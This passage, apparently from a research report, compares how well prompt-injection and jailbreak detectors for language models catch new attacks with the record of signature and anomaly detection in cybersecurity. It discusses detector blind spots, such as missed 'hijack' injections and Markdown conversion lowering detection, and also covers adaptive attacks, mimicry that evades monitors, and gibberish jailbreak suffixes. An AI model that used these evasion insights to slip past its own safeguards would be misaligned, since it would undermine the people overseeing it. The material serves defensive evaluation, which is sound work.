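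The detectors missed 1–14% of jailbreaks but 69–97% of "hijack" injections, which sit inside a document and change the model's task without asking for anything harmful, for example by telling it to answer in another language. The detectors had already missed 53–84% of attacks in the benchmark used to set the threshold, so their poor score on hijacks was not simply a fall from a good one. The threshold also transferred poorly to harmless documents, 40% of which Protect AI's detector flagged.

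The detectors seem to fail partly because they respond to the wrong features. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model reacts mainly to harmful wording and hardly reacts to instructions that sound harmless. Protect AI's detector gave such instructions an average attack probability of 52% when they stood alone and 7% when they were inside a document. When any of the three detectors missed an attack, it usually rated the attack probability at about 1% or less. An operator therefore could not catch most of these missed attacks by sending uncertain cases to a person.

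Biswas also ran the injections against two small open-weight models. About two in five worked, and the injections the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught.

Even the ranking of detectors can change with the test. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several types of detector on three public datasets and tested them on three combinations of datasets the detectors hadn't seen. No type was best on all three combinations. When the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words, a simple model based on word frequencies was competitive with much larger neural networks.

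The detection rate sometimes falls even when the attack stays the same. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injections in web pages, converting the page to Markdown, a plain-text format, reduced the share of attacks detected by about 14 to 16 percentage points, though the injected instruction remained intact. Detection also predicted behavior poorly. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognized it as an attack in a separate test.

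### When good scores carry over

Some held-out tests give excellent results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers left out one of four attack families at a time, and AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family with no false alarms.

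This is evidence that a detector can handle techniques it has never seen. But all four families have the same goal, which gives the detector something constant to detect. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training ones, so AdvGuard may have benefited from the kind of shortcut Fomin describes. Testing it on harmless prompts from a new source would help settle this.

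*BASIS* (2026) reports similar transfer among six types of prompt injection. A probe trained on any one type could separate attacks of the other types from harmless text almost perfectly, although training on all six gave better-calibrated confidence. The attacks were all non-adaptive, and some types were closely related, such as a "combined" type. The result suggests that developers don't need an example of every technique, but it doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to fool it.

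The number of prompts in a test can also exaggerate its variety. *Beyond AUROC*, a 2026 study of jailbreak detectors, found that one set in a published attack collection mostly repeated the same request with different endings, and replaced it with a set of 850 distinct requests. A detector could have passed the original set by recognizing that one request, so a high score on hundreds of prompts would have shown little more than a single success.

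### What a low success rate justifies

A single genuinely successful attack proves that a defense has a weakness under the test's conditions, but testers have to check that the success is genuine. In an experiment with StruQ, an automated attacker that could choose its own target phrase learned to score well by repeating a string many times. This shows only that language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

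If every attack in a test fails, the tester can estimate an upper limit on how often attacks of the same kind succeed. Suppose that such attacks succeed with probability *p*, and the tester makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no successes can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

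For the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode, this gives a limit of about 0.4%. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios with ten runs each, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives a weaker limit, which is that an attack would succeed within ten tries in at most about 4% of such scenarios.

Both limits apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. More attempts would lower the limits, but they still wouldn't apply to an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack or takes a different route, because that attacker isn't drawing at random from the tester's collection. For such attackers, a tester can report only how hard someone tried to break the defense, what that person knew about it, and that the attempt failed.

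## What did signatures of known attacks catch and miss in cybersecurity?

Antivirus programs and network monitors have relied on signatures, or descriptions of known attacks, for decades. Signatures catch repeats of old attacks and some new attacks that resemble them. In tests, they have caught between 17% and 95% of new attacks, probably because some signatures are much more general than others and some "new" attacks differ much more from known ones.

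### How a signature works

The simplest signature is a piece of text that appears in an attack and rarely anywhere else. Suppose every email in a fraud campaign contains the made-up phrase "purple-elephant-42". Snort, a free program that inspects network traffic, could flag those emails with this rule:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 25 (msg:"Fraud campaign phrase"; content:"purple-elephant-42"; sid:1000001;)
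```

The part before the parentheses specifies which traffic to inspect, here any connection to port 25, where mail servers usually receive mail. Inside the parentheses, `msg` is the label on the alert, `content` is the text to search for, and `sid` is the rule's ID number.

This rule catches every exact copy of the email that travels unencrypted. It misses "purple elephant 42" without the hyphens. It also misses the phrase inside an attachment, because mail programs usually convert attachments to base64. It raises a false alarm when an employee emails a colleague a warning that quotes the phrase. Real rules can be more flexible, for example by ignoring capitalization or checking the length of a field.

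Someone has to see an attack before anyone can write a signature for it. The vendor gets a sample, finds a feature that sets it apart, checks that harmless files or traffic don't share that feature, and sends the new signature to customers. Until it arrives, customers have only the older signatures. By 2012, most antivirus vendors had shortened this wait with daily or hourly updates or online lookups on their servers, according to *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), a report from the Austrian testing lab AV-Comparatives. But some products that relied heavily on online lookups still missed many of the lab's March samples in June.

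### Old network rules against newer attacks

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before the defender knows about it or has a fix. In tests of detectors, the term also means an attack newer than the detector's rules. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the common claim that signatures cannot detect zero-days at all.

Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. The rules could in theory have covered 173 of these attacks, and the other 183 were newer than the rules. On average, Snort detected 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the newer ones.

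An old rule can catch a new attack if it matches something the new attack shares with an earlier one. Suppose a program crashes when it receives a username longer than 1,000 characters, and attackers use the crash to run their own code. A rule that matches the attackers' code misses attacks that exploit the same flaw to run different code. Flagging any username over 1,000 characters catches every attack on this flaw, and may also catch attacks on a similar flaw that nobody has found yet. The narrower rule can also catch a new attack if the attackers exploit a different flaw but run the same code.

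Joel Esler (2013), who worked at Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, wrote on the program's mailing list that its rule writers "quite often" find that an existing rule already covers a flaw. They call this prior coverage, and they may only need to add a reference to the old rule.

Some of these detections are of little use because the rule also flags a lot of harmless traffic or an attacker could easily avoid it. Holm checked the rules that had caught the newer attacks for both problems and conservatively estimated a detection rate of 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183 attacks, which is less than half the original figure.

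Snort detected only 54% of the attacks that its rules could have covered. Some of the missed attacks may have exploited flaws that nobody had written a rule for. For others, the rule may have described a different way of exploiting the flaw.

### Antivirus products frozen on a date

AV-Comparatives ran a similar test on antivirus products. It stopped updating each product on a certain date, cut off its internet access, and then tested it on malicious software that appeared after that date. A product that only compared files with a list of known malicious files would have scored close to zero. The products did better because they also used *heuristics*, which are looser rules about what malicious files tend to look like.

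In 2012, the lab froze the products on March 1 and tested them on 4,138 new samples. Scanning alone detected between 47% and 95% of the samples. For the eleven vendors that opted in, the lab also ran each sample the scan had missed to see whether the product would block it based on its behavior. The table gives results for seven of the products.

| Product | Detected by scanning | Detected or blocked in total | Harmless files flagged |
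|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo | 95% | not tested | 149 |
| Kaspersky | 90% | 97% | 9 |
| BitDefender | 82% | 97% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 77% | not tested | 0 |
| PC Tools | 53% | 82% | 22 |
| GFI | 51% | 51% | 79 |
| AhnLab | 47% | not tested | 64 |

BitDefender did well on both detection by scanning and false alarms, while GFI and AhnLab had many false alarms and still missed about half of the samples, so some vendors had written better heuristics than others. Qihoo had the highest detection rate by scanning but also the most false alarms, as one would expect from a product that flags anything slightly suspicious. Behavior blocking helped PC Tools a lot but added nothing for four of the eleven products that took part.

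AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) found a similar spread three years later. This time the test included behavior blocking for all twelve products, which protected against 47% to 99% of 1,463 new samples and raised between 1 and 77 false alarms each. Emsisoft scored 76%, but it blocked only 777 samples by itself. It left the decision on another 667 to the user, and the lab gave half credit for those.

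These products scored far higher than Snort did in Holm's test, but the two tests used different meanings of "new". In 2012, AV-Comparatives collected samples that had appeared within about a day of the freeze, and it noted that this short period had raised scores compared with earlier years. Many of the samples were also variants of existing malware, which may share a lot of code with their predecessors. For Snort to detect Holm's attacks, they had to resemble something in an old rule set. The antivirus results are therefore good evidence about detecting new variants of current malware within a day or so, but weak evidence about detecting the following year's malware or a new kind of attack.

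False alarms can make even an accurate signature system hard to use. In several evaluations of Snort, well over 90% of alerts were false. Operators who see that many false alarms will probably turn off rules, including some that would have caught a real attack.

### Which changes cost the attacker most

Attackers can change their attacks, so it matters how much work a signature forces them to do. In 2013, the security specialist David Bianco introduced a ranking for this called the Pyramid of Pain. Cisco's *The Canadian Bacon* (2020) explains that the "pain" is the attacker's difficulty in carrying on once defenders block a certain kind of clue.

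| What the defender detects | What the attacker has to change | Bianco's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents | One character anywhere in the file | Trivial |
| An internet address | The server or connection used for the attack | Easy |
| A domain name | The registered name | Simple |
| Traces on a computer or network, such as an unusual file name | The settings or code that leave the trace | Annoying |
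| A tool | The program itself, by finding or writing another | Challenging |
| Behavior, such as how the attacker steals passwords | The way the attacker works | Tough |

Defenders tend to start at the top of this table because those clues are the easiest to get. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, the company where Bianco worked, notes that fingerprints and internet addresses are relatively easy to collect and load into security tools, while behavior is harder to identify and apply.

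ATT&CK, a public catalog from the American nonprofit MITRE, helps defenders by listing techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. But a defender who knows a technique can still detect it in a way that is easy to evade. *Summiting the Pyramid*, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023, scores detections by how hard they are to evade. It traces the idea to Bianco's argument that detecting behavior makes more work for the attacker (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024).

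The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says it is best to detect behavior that every version of an attack technique requires, and uses scheduled tasks as an example. Windows lets users schedule a program to start at a certain time, and intruders use this feature to restart their own programs. A defender could watch for the typed command that creates such a task, but an attacker can create one without typing the command. The entry that Windows itself can record whenever someone creates a task is harder to avoid.

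Legitimate programs also schedule tasks, so an alert on every new task would be hard to evade but would go off all the time. The defender therefore has to add conditions, and each one gives the attacker another possible way around the rule. Like any list of known attacks, a catalog of observed techniques can also miss what isn't on it. A detector for scheduled tasks doesn't help against an intruder who doesn't need to schedule a task.

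The same ranking applies to the company email assistant. An attacker can get around a blocked sender by using a new email address, and around blocked wording by paraphrasing. Both defenses are near the top of the table, as are most static filters built from old prompts. But an attacker who wants the company's invoices has to get them out of the mailbox, whatever the email says.

### How often attackers reuse what worked before

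The best argument for preparing for past methods of attack is that many attackers still use them. Some of the evidence comes from Maddie Stone, a researcher at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered flaws in widely used software. She reviewed the zero-days that attackers were known to have exploited each year.

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, counted 24 zero-day flaws exploited that year. Six closely resembled flaws already public, although Stone doubts that anyone had really exploited one of them, a Firefox flaw. Some of the new attacks changed only a line or two of an earlier attack's code. For example, an attack on a Windows printing component differed from an earlier one mainly in the ID number of the message it sent.

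Only two of the 58 zero-days from 2021 stood out as novel, according to *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022). Both came from the same set of attacks on iPhones. One was an ordinary programming error, but the way attackers exploited it impressed Project Zero.

The share of variants rose in 2022. In a mid-year review, Stone (2022) found that at least nine of 18 zero-days were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports 17 of 41, or 41%, for the full year. More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of ones that attackers had exploited in the previous two years.

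Stone blames many of these variants on incomplete fixes. Vendors often block the exact path an attack took and leave the underlying flaw in place, so the fix has the same weakness as a narrow signature. One group exploited four similar flaws in Internet Explorer between late 2018 and early 2020 with the same method. After Microsoft released a fix for one of them, the original demonstration of the attack still worked. Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* reports that in November 2023, Microsoft released a narrow fix for a way around SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns about untrusted files. By December, a group called Water Hydra was exploiting a new way around SmartScreen.

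Old flaws can also come back by accident. Developers of Apple's browser engine fixed a flaw in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. Stone argues that better fixes and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022. A regression test repeats an old attack after each change to the software to check that the fix still works. An AI developer who replaces a model every few months has the same reason to keep old attacks in the test suite.

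Stone's counts include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, and Google's count for 2021 later grew from 58 to 69. Defenders are probably better at spotting attacks that resemble earlier ones, so the true share of novel attacks could be higher than Stone's figures suggest. This bias is hard to correct, and Stone says that nobody can know what proportion of zero-days comes to light.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, counted 90 exploited zero-days. It doesn't give the share that were variants, but it found that familiar kinds of programming error remained common. It also found that attackers were changing their routes. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, a big drop from 2021 and 2022, which Google attributes partly to stronger browser defenses and partly to attackers hiding better. Browsers run web pages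 in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area that limits the damage a malicious page can do. All the sandbox escapes that Google identified in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. This is some evidence that closing off an old route works, and that determined attackers then look for another.

### Most known flaws are never used

Attackers also exploit only a small share of published software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Some of the 495 were published earlier, and attackers may still exploit more of the new ones, so 1.4% only approximates the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. CyberScoop reports a stricter count for 2025, when attackers exploited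 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1%.

These figures are a good reason to fix the flaws that attackers are already using before working through the rest. They don't reveal how many attacks are new. For that, it is more useful to know whether attackers got to a flaw before the public did, and here the sources disagree:

- Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication. The median flaw took 80 days to go from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.
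- The security company Flashpoint found that more than 80% of the exploited flaws it had tracked over four years were not zero-days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*.
- Google's security firm Mandiant found the opposite for 2023. Of 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year, 97 were zero-days, or 70%, as Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reports.

The companies probably disagree mostly because they sampled different flaws. Mandiant looked at flaws disclosed in a single year, which leaves out older flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023. VulnCheck's list includes older flaws, and a third of it concerns website software, especially WordPress plugins. All three companies also count flaws instead of attacks. A flaw that a government used against ten journalists counts the same as one that criminals used against ten thousand websites, so public flaws may account for a much larger share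 of attacks than of the flaws counted.

Mandiant's 70% figure is also less of a problem than it appears for defenders who study old attacks, because a zero-day isn't necessarily a new kind of flaw. If Stone's counts are roughly right, a large minority of zero-days are closely related to flaws that someone had already reported.

### Updating an AI filter after one example

Software vendors can sometimes remove a flaw completely, but nobody has found a way to do that for jailbreaks. AI developers may therefore have to update their defenses after each new attack, as antivirus vendors do. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this could work if the developer had seen only a few examples of an attack.

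Peng and colleagues used six published jailbreak strategies, including PAIR and a cipher attack that encodes the request. For each strategy, the defender got at least one successful example. A language model then generated up to 1,000 imitations of the example, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with ordinary chats, to retrain a filter that screens requests before they reach the main model. They also adjusted the filter so that it would refuse about as many requests as before.

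They then attacked three models behind the updated filter. After an update with one example of each strategy, attacks that used the same strategies on new requests succeeded 99.6% less often. Unseen variants of the strategies succeeded 93.6% less often. If 50 of every 100 variants had worked before the update, about three would have worked afterward.

Much of this came from the imitations. When the filter was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across familiar and unseen variants. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded.

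Peng and colleagues also tried a defense much closer to a Snort rule, in which a language model wrote text patterns that matched the attacks. Patterns written from one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they held up much worse than the retrained filter when the attacks changed. Narrow text patterns seem to have the same weakness in cybersecurity and AI security, and a filter can do better if it is trained on enough varied examples.

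However, the unseen variants differed from the known attacks only in wording or technique. The cipher attack, for example, switched from a letter-shifting code or numeric character codes to Morse code, and another attack included more examples of bad behavior in the prompt. The filter had been given an example of every strategy in the test, so the results don't show how it would handle a seventh strategy, let alone a new class of attack.

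Nobody tried to adapt an attack to the updated filter either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it, and Nasr and colleagues later showed how badly other filters can do against attackers who adapt. The refusal rates for harmless requests may also be too low, because the ordinary chats used in training came from the same collection as those used to measure them.

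Developers have since updated safeguards in a similar way, as Anthropic did for auto mode and OpenAI for GPT-5.6. Auto mode's update caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. That is well short of 93.6%, but the two tests differ in almost every other respect, including what counted as an attack. OpenAI learns from its own automated attackers, so it doesn't need an outsider to succeed first.

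A developer that does wait for outsiders has to notice when their attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues assume it can recognize a harmful answer after the model has sent it, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow. They expect rapid updates to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do real damage, because an update would come too late if a single answer were enough.

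## Did anomaly detection catch the attacks that signatures missed?

Anomaly detectors have caught attacks that no signature described, mostly when they monitored something narrow with stable behavior, such as a single program. They have tended to raise too many false alarms on busy networks, and attackers who know how a detector works can sometimes make an attack look normal.

In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the assumption behind anomaly detection, that exploiting a system's flaws requires using the system abnormally. If so, a defender who knows what normal use looks like can spot an attack without having seen it before. The assumption doesn't address how often harmless use also looks abnormal, and the resulting false alarms have caused at least as much trouble as attacks that look normal.

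### Learning how one program behaves

Most early anomaly detectors built profiles of users, whose habits are erratic, and critics complained about the false alarms. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. Their detector used *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file. A busy program makes millions of these calls and may never repeat the whole sequence, but the order of calls within short stretches was very consistent.

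To learn what is normal, the detector slides a small window along a record of the program's calls and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. Here is an example from the paper, in which `mmap` maps a file into memory and `getrlimit` checks a resource limit:

```
normal:  open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
new:     open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
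```

If the detector checks the three calls after each call, the normal record includes pairs such as `read` directly after `open` and `mmap` two or three places after `open`. The new record differs only in its fourth call, but this creates four pairs that the normal record lacks, including one `open` directly after another. A record of eight calls has 18 pairs at these distances, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

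The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix computers. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to cover as many kinds of normal use as they could, including very long messages and ones that bounced. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then attacked sendmail and a printing program called lpr, which had its own profile. The table gives results for a window of six calls.

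| Event | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through an oversized log message, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack through an outdated mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Attack on lpr | 1.4% |
| Two attacks on sendmail that failed because of earlier fixes | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless forwarding loop | 1.8% |

The detector had no description of any of these attacks, yet all of them left mismatches. The forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep forwarding the same message to each other, also left mismatches and scored higher than the "decode" attack. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would therefore also flag the loop. The loop isn't an intrusion, though an administrator would probably want to know about it.

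Forrest and colleagues didn't choose a threshold, and they wrote the normal messages themselves, so the experiment gives no false positive rate for real email. They also expected to miss attacks in which the program does nothing unusual, such as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

Later experiments recorded programs in everyday use. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that the profile of lpr at an MIT laboratory also stopped growing after a while. Only 29% of the call sequences in that profile appeared in the profile of lpr at the University of New Mexico. Each site therefore has to learn its own profile, which is more work for the defender but makes it harder for an attacker to know what will look normal.

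### Why a small false positive rate can be too high

Even an anomaly detector that catches every attack can be useless if attacks are rare enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows this with an imaginary site of a few dozen computers. Each day the site logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions, which affect ten records each. Intrusions therefore account for 20 of the million records, a base rate of 0.00002.

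The security officer wants to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

share of alarms that are real = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of intrusion records that the detector flags, and *f* is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction counts real alarms, and the bottom adds the false ones. With perfect detection, *d* is 1, and the site gets these results:

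| False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | about 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

If a detector flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records by mistake, 98% of its alarms are false. Lowering this false positive rate helps much more than catching more intrusions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real for a detector that catches only 70% of intrusion records, compared with 67% for one that catches them all.

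Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, which reduces the first row to two real alarms and about 100 false ones. One person could check them all, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep doing so. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggest that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Axelsson admits that the base rate is a guess. The rate would be higher at a site under constant attack, or if an intruder used a stolen account for weeks and left traces in thousands of records. A detector can wait for several anomalies close together before it raises an alarm. Forrest and colleagues did this because attacks on programs usually produced anomalies in clusters, though this rule gives an attacker a reason to work slowly.

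The same arithmetic applies to signatures, as Snort's many false alerts show. But anomaly detectors seemed further from the required rate when Axelsson compared published results. Two that used statistics on users' behavior had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based detector in a US military test came close to 1 in 100,000, and so did a statistical model of system calls, the kind of data Forrest and colleagues had used. These results came from only three studies with different data, so they are weak evidence about anomaly detection in general, but they fit the idea that programs are easier to profile than people.

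### Why finding something unusual is not enough

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few organizations relied on them. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) tried to explain why machine learning had worked so much better in other fields.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at finding similarity than novelty. A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, then classifies a new message by which group it resembles. An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic flags everything else as suspicious. This works well only if the training examples cover nearly all normal traffic, which they rarely do on a large network. People install new programs, devices break in odd ways, and a popular video can change an office's traffic within minutes.

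Mistakes also do more harm in security. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Even when a system correctly detects something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, because a sudden burst of data at 3 a.m. may come from a thief or from a new backup schedule.

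Sommer and Paxson conclude that these tools are better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones, even though finding new attacks is anomaly detection's main selling point. Their argument applies best to mixed network traffic. It is weaker for a program like sendmail, which does so few different things that a profile can cover nearly all of them.

### The trouble with the test data

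Sommer and Paxson also criticize the data researchers use to evaluate detectors. Real traffic contains private information, and nobody can be sure which connections in it are malicious. The best-known alternative to real traffic came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999.

To produce the 1998 data, the laboratory built a closed network, used traffic generators to imitate a medium-sized Air Force base, and inserted attacks by hand (KDnuggets, 2007). Everyone therefore knew exactly which connections were attacks. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh called some of the methods questionable and warned that they may have biased the results. The laboratory had published little about how it checked that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic.

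Axelsson notes that detection rates fell sharply when the test included unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms didn't rise to match. He suspects this was because the attacks had changed between training and testing while the harmless traffic had not. If so, a detector's model of normal traffic could have been far too narrow without the test revealing it. Fomin's prompt classifiers had a similar advantage when trained and tested on the same datasets.

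Researchers kept using the DARPA data anyway. In *Language Models for Detection of Unknown Attacks in Network Traffic*, Rieck and Laskov (2007) acknowledged its flaws and outdated attacks but called it the only major dataset on which other people could reproduce results. They tested their detector on it and also created a second dataset.

### A test in which anomaly detection beat signatures

Rieck and Laskov's detector did very well on the new data. It cuts the contents of each network connection into short strings and measures how much the connection differs from the ones most similar to it. The greater the difference, the higher the anomaly score. The detector needs no examples of attacks and no separate training on normal traffic. The paper's title mentions language models, but the detector has little in common with today's.

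A professional tester launched 27 kinds of attack on web, file-transfer and mail servers. The detector caught more than 80% of the attacks with no false alarms, and it separated 18 of the 27 kinds perfectly from harmless traffic. It clearly outperformed Snort with its default rules. All but one of the attacks had been public for months before that version of Snort was released, but Snort had no rule for some of them and missed small variations of others. Snort missed one attack on a mail server because the attacker opened the conversation with "EHLO" instead of the equally valid greeting "HELO".

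The detector caught attacks that signatures missed, although these attacks were new only to the detector. The 80% figure also depends on choosing the best string length for each type of traffic, which an administrator couldn't do in advance. A version that split the traffic into words avoided this problem and was only slightly less accurate than the best version that didn't require a fixed length.

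To catch every instance of one attack on a file server, the detector would have had to flag 68% of the harmless connections as well. The attacker's file traveled over a separate channel that the detector didn't monitor, so better analysis of the monitored traffic would not have helped.

The lack of false alarms is less impressive because attacks were so common in the tests. They made up between 2% and 14% of the connections, compared with 0.002% of the records in Axelsson's example. Each test sample had only 1,000 connections, and Rieck and Laskov averaged their results over 30 samples. Even if all 30 were independent, seeing no false alarms in nearly 30,000 harmless connections would only support a false positive rate below about 1 in 10,000. If attacks were as rare as Axelsson assumes, a detector with that rate could raise five false alarms for every real one. The harmless web and file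 traffic also came from people in the researchers' own laboratory, who probably did fewer unusual things than the users of a large company.

Rieck and Laskov then used their method to write signatures automatically. Signatures built only from examples of attacks caught 30–60% of the attacks in a separate part of the data. When the signatures also accounted for strings typical of normal traffic, they caught 80–100% with no false alarms. This fits Sommer and Paxson's view that learning works best with examples of both attacks and normal traffic. It also suggests that an anomaly detector could find the first instance of an attack, a person could confirm it, and a signature could catch the repeats.

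### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

None of the attackers in these tests tried to avoid the anomaly detector. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied what happens when attackers do. They define a *mimicry attack* as one that disguises an intrusion as the normal behavior the detector has learned.

Such attacks are possible because a detector measures only part of what a program does. Forrest and colleagues' detector recorded which system calls a program made and in what order, but not what the calls acted on, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. An attacker can therefore do damage through behavior the detector doesn't measure while keeping the rest normal.

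Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a later detector from the same line of research. They took an existing attack that pH would have detected and rewrote it so that it still worked but raised no alarm. They assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and roughly what it considered normal, which was reasonable because anyone could read the program's code and an attacker could study similar computers.

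Forrest and colleagues reply in their 2008 review that mimicry is harder than it sounds. The attacker usually has to get their own code running inside the program first, and disguising the attack makes that code longer. One published example needed 128 extra system calls to hide an attack that used eight. The profiles of lpr at MIT and New Mexico also had little in common, so a disguise that works at one site may fail at another.

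That last point gives the defender only limited help. Wagner and Soto note that an attacker needs to know only enough of the target's normal behavior, not its whole profile, and could look for patterns that many similar computers share. Forrest and colleagues concede that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade almost any detector that relies on system calls if the computer has no other defense.

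Researchers responded by measuring more. One group added the details of each call to the profile and detected more attacks, but its system ran four to ten times slower. Another danger, which Axelsson mentions, is that an intruder gradually teaches a detector to accept malicious activity as normal. This is hard to rule out if the detector keeps updating its profile.

Wagner and Soto also criticized researchers for usually testing anomaly detectors on attacks that were popular at the time. A detector could pass that test because few people had a reason to evade it yet. Once enough organizations installed it, attackers would start building evasion into their tools. The test scores could therefore reflect only how well a detector caught known attacks, even though anomaly detection doesn't need a list of them.

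### Narrow signals and several layers

Later systems mostly used anomaly detection for limited jobs, or together with other defenses. One way to tolerate false alarms is to make them less disruptive. When pH finds an unusual system call, it delays the call instead of shutting the program down. A single anomaly causes a delay too short to notice, but a cluster can hold a program up for hours or days, long enough for many network connections to close on their own. Users hardly notice most false alarms, and an administrator can override a long delay.

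Hewlett-Packard used a similar idea in a network security product. An infected computer often tries to contact many others in quick succession, so the product slows down any machine that opens new connections unusually fast. This narrow signal doesn't depend on which flaw the attacker exploited, and most computers rarely need to contact hundreds of unfamiliar machines in a minute. An attack can avoid the limit by spreading more slowly, but that gives defenders more time to respond.

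Sana Security's Primary Response product combined system-call monitoring with a layer that stopped attackers from inserting their own code into a program, which most mimicry attacks require. A second layer blocked unusual system calls that changed files and checked the details of those calls. An attacker who got past the first layer without inserting code still had to make the program handle files in its usual way to get past the second.

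*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) describes Zeek, a free program for networks that combines the two approaches differently. Experts write scripts that define which features of an application's traffic matter, and Zeek flags departures from the normal profile of those features. It can detect some attacks on websites because they put unusual characters into a web request. This avoids part of the problem Sommer and Paxson describe, since a person has already decided which kinds of oddity are worth an alarm.

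Rieck and Laskov's detector inspected the contents of traffic, which encryption has made harder. Rimmer and colleagues consider such inspection increasingly obsolete and describe a shift toward *flow* records, which summarize who communicated with whom, when, and how much data they sent. Flow records are also much smaller than the traffic itself, and some systems use them to monitor all traffic and inspect the contents of only the few connections that seem suspicious.

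Rimmer and colleagues find anomaly detection promising because attacks keep changing, even though intrusion detectors still raise false alarms and miss attacks after 40 years of work. Anomaly detection might help most against the long-running spying campaigns they describe. The intruders may get in through an unknown flaw, then infect only a few computers and rarely contact outside computers. But they usually want to steal data, and a large transfer out of the network can show up in flow records however they got in. Patient intruders could still copy the files in small amounts that look like ordinary traffic.

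## Can anomaly detection protect language models and AI agents?

Anomaly detection looks most promising for agents that do one narrow job. On general chatbots, anomaly detectors have missed most jailbreaks when set to flag only 1% of harmless requests, and even that rate is far too high for a large service.

### Improbable text

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model can therefore measure how improbable a text is. This measure is called *perplexity*, and for a text of *n* tokens it works like this:

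log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

An ordinary sentence has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while random characters have high perplexity. The optimized strings that GCG adds to a request are usually gibberish, so they should stand out.

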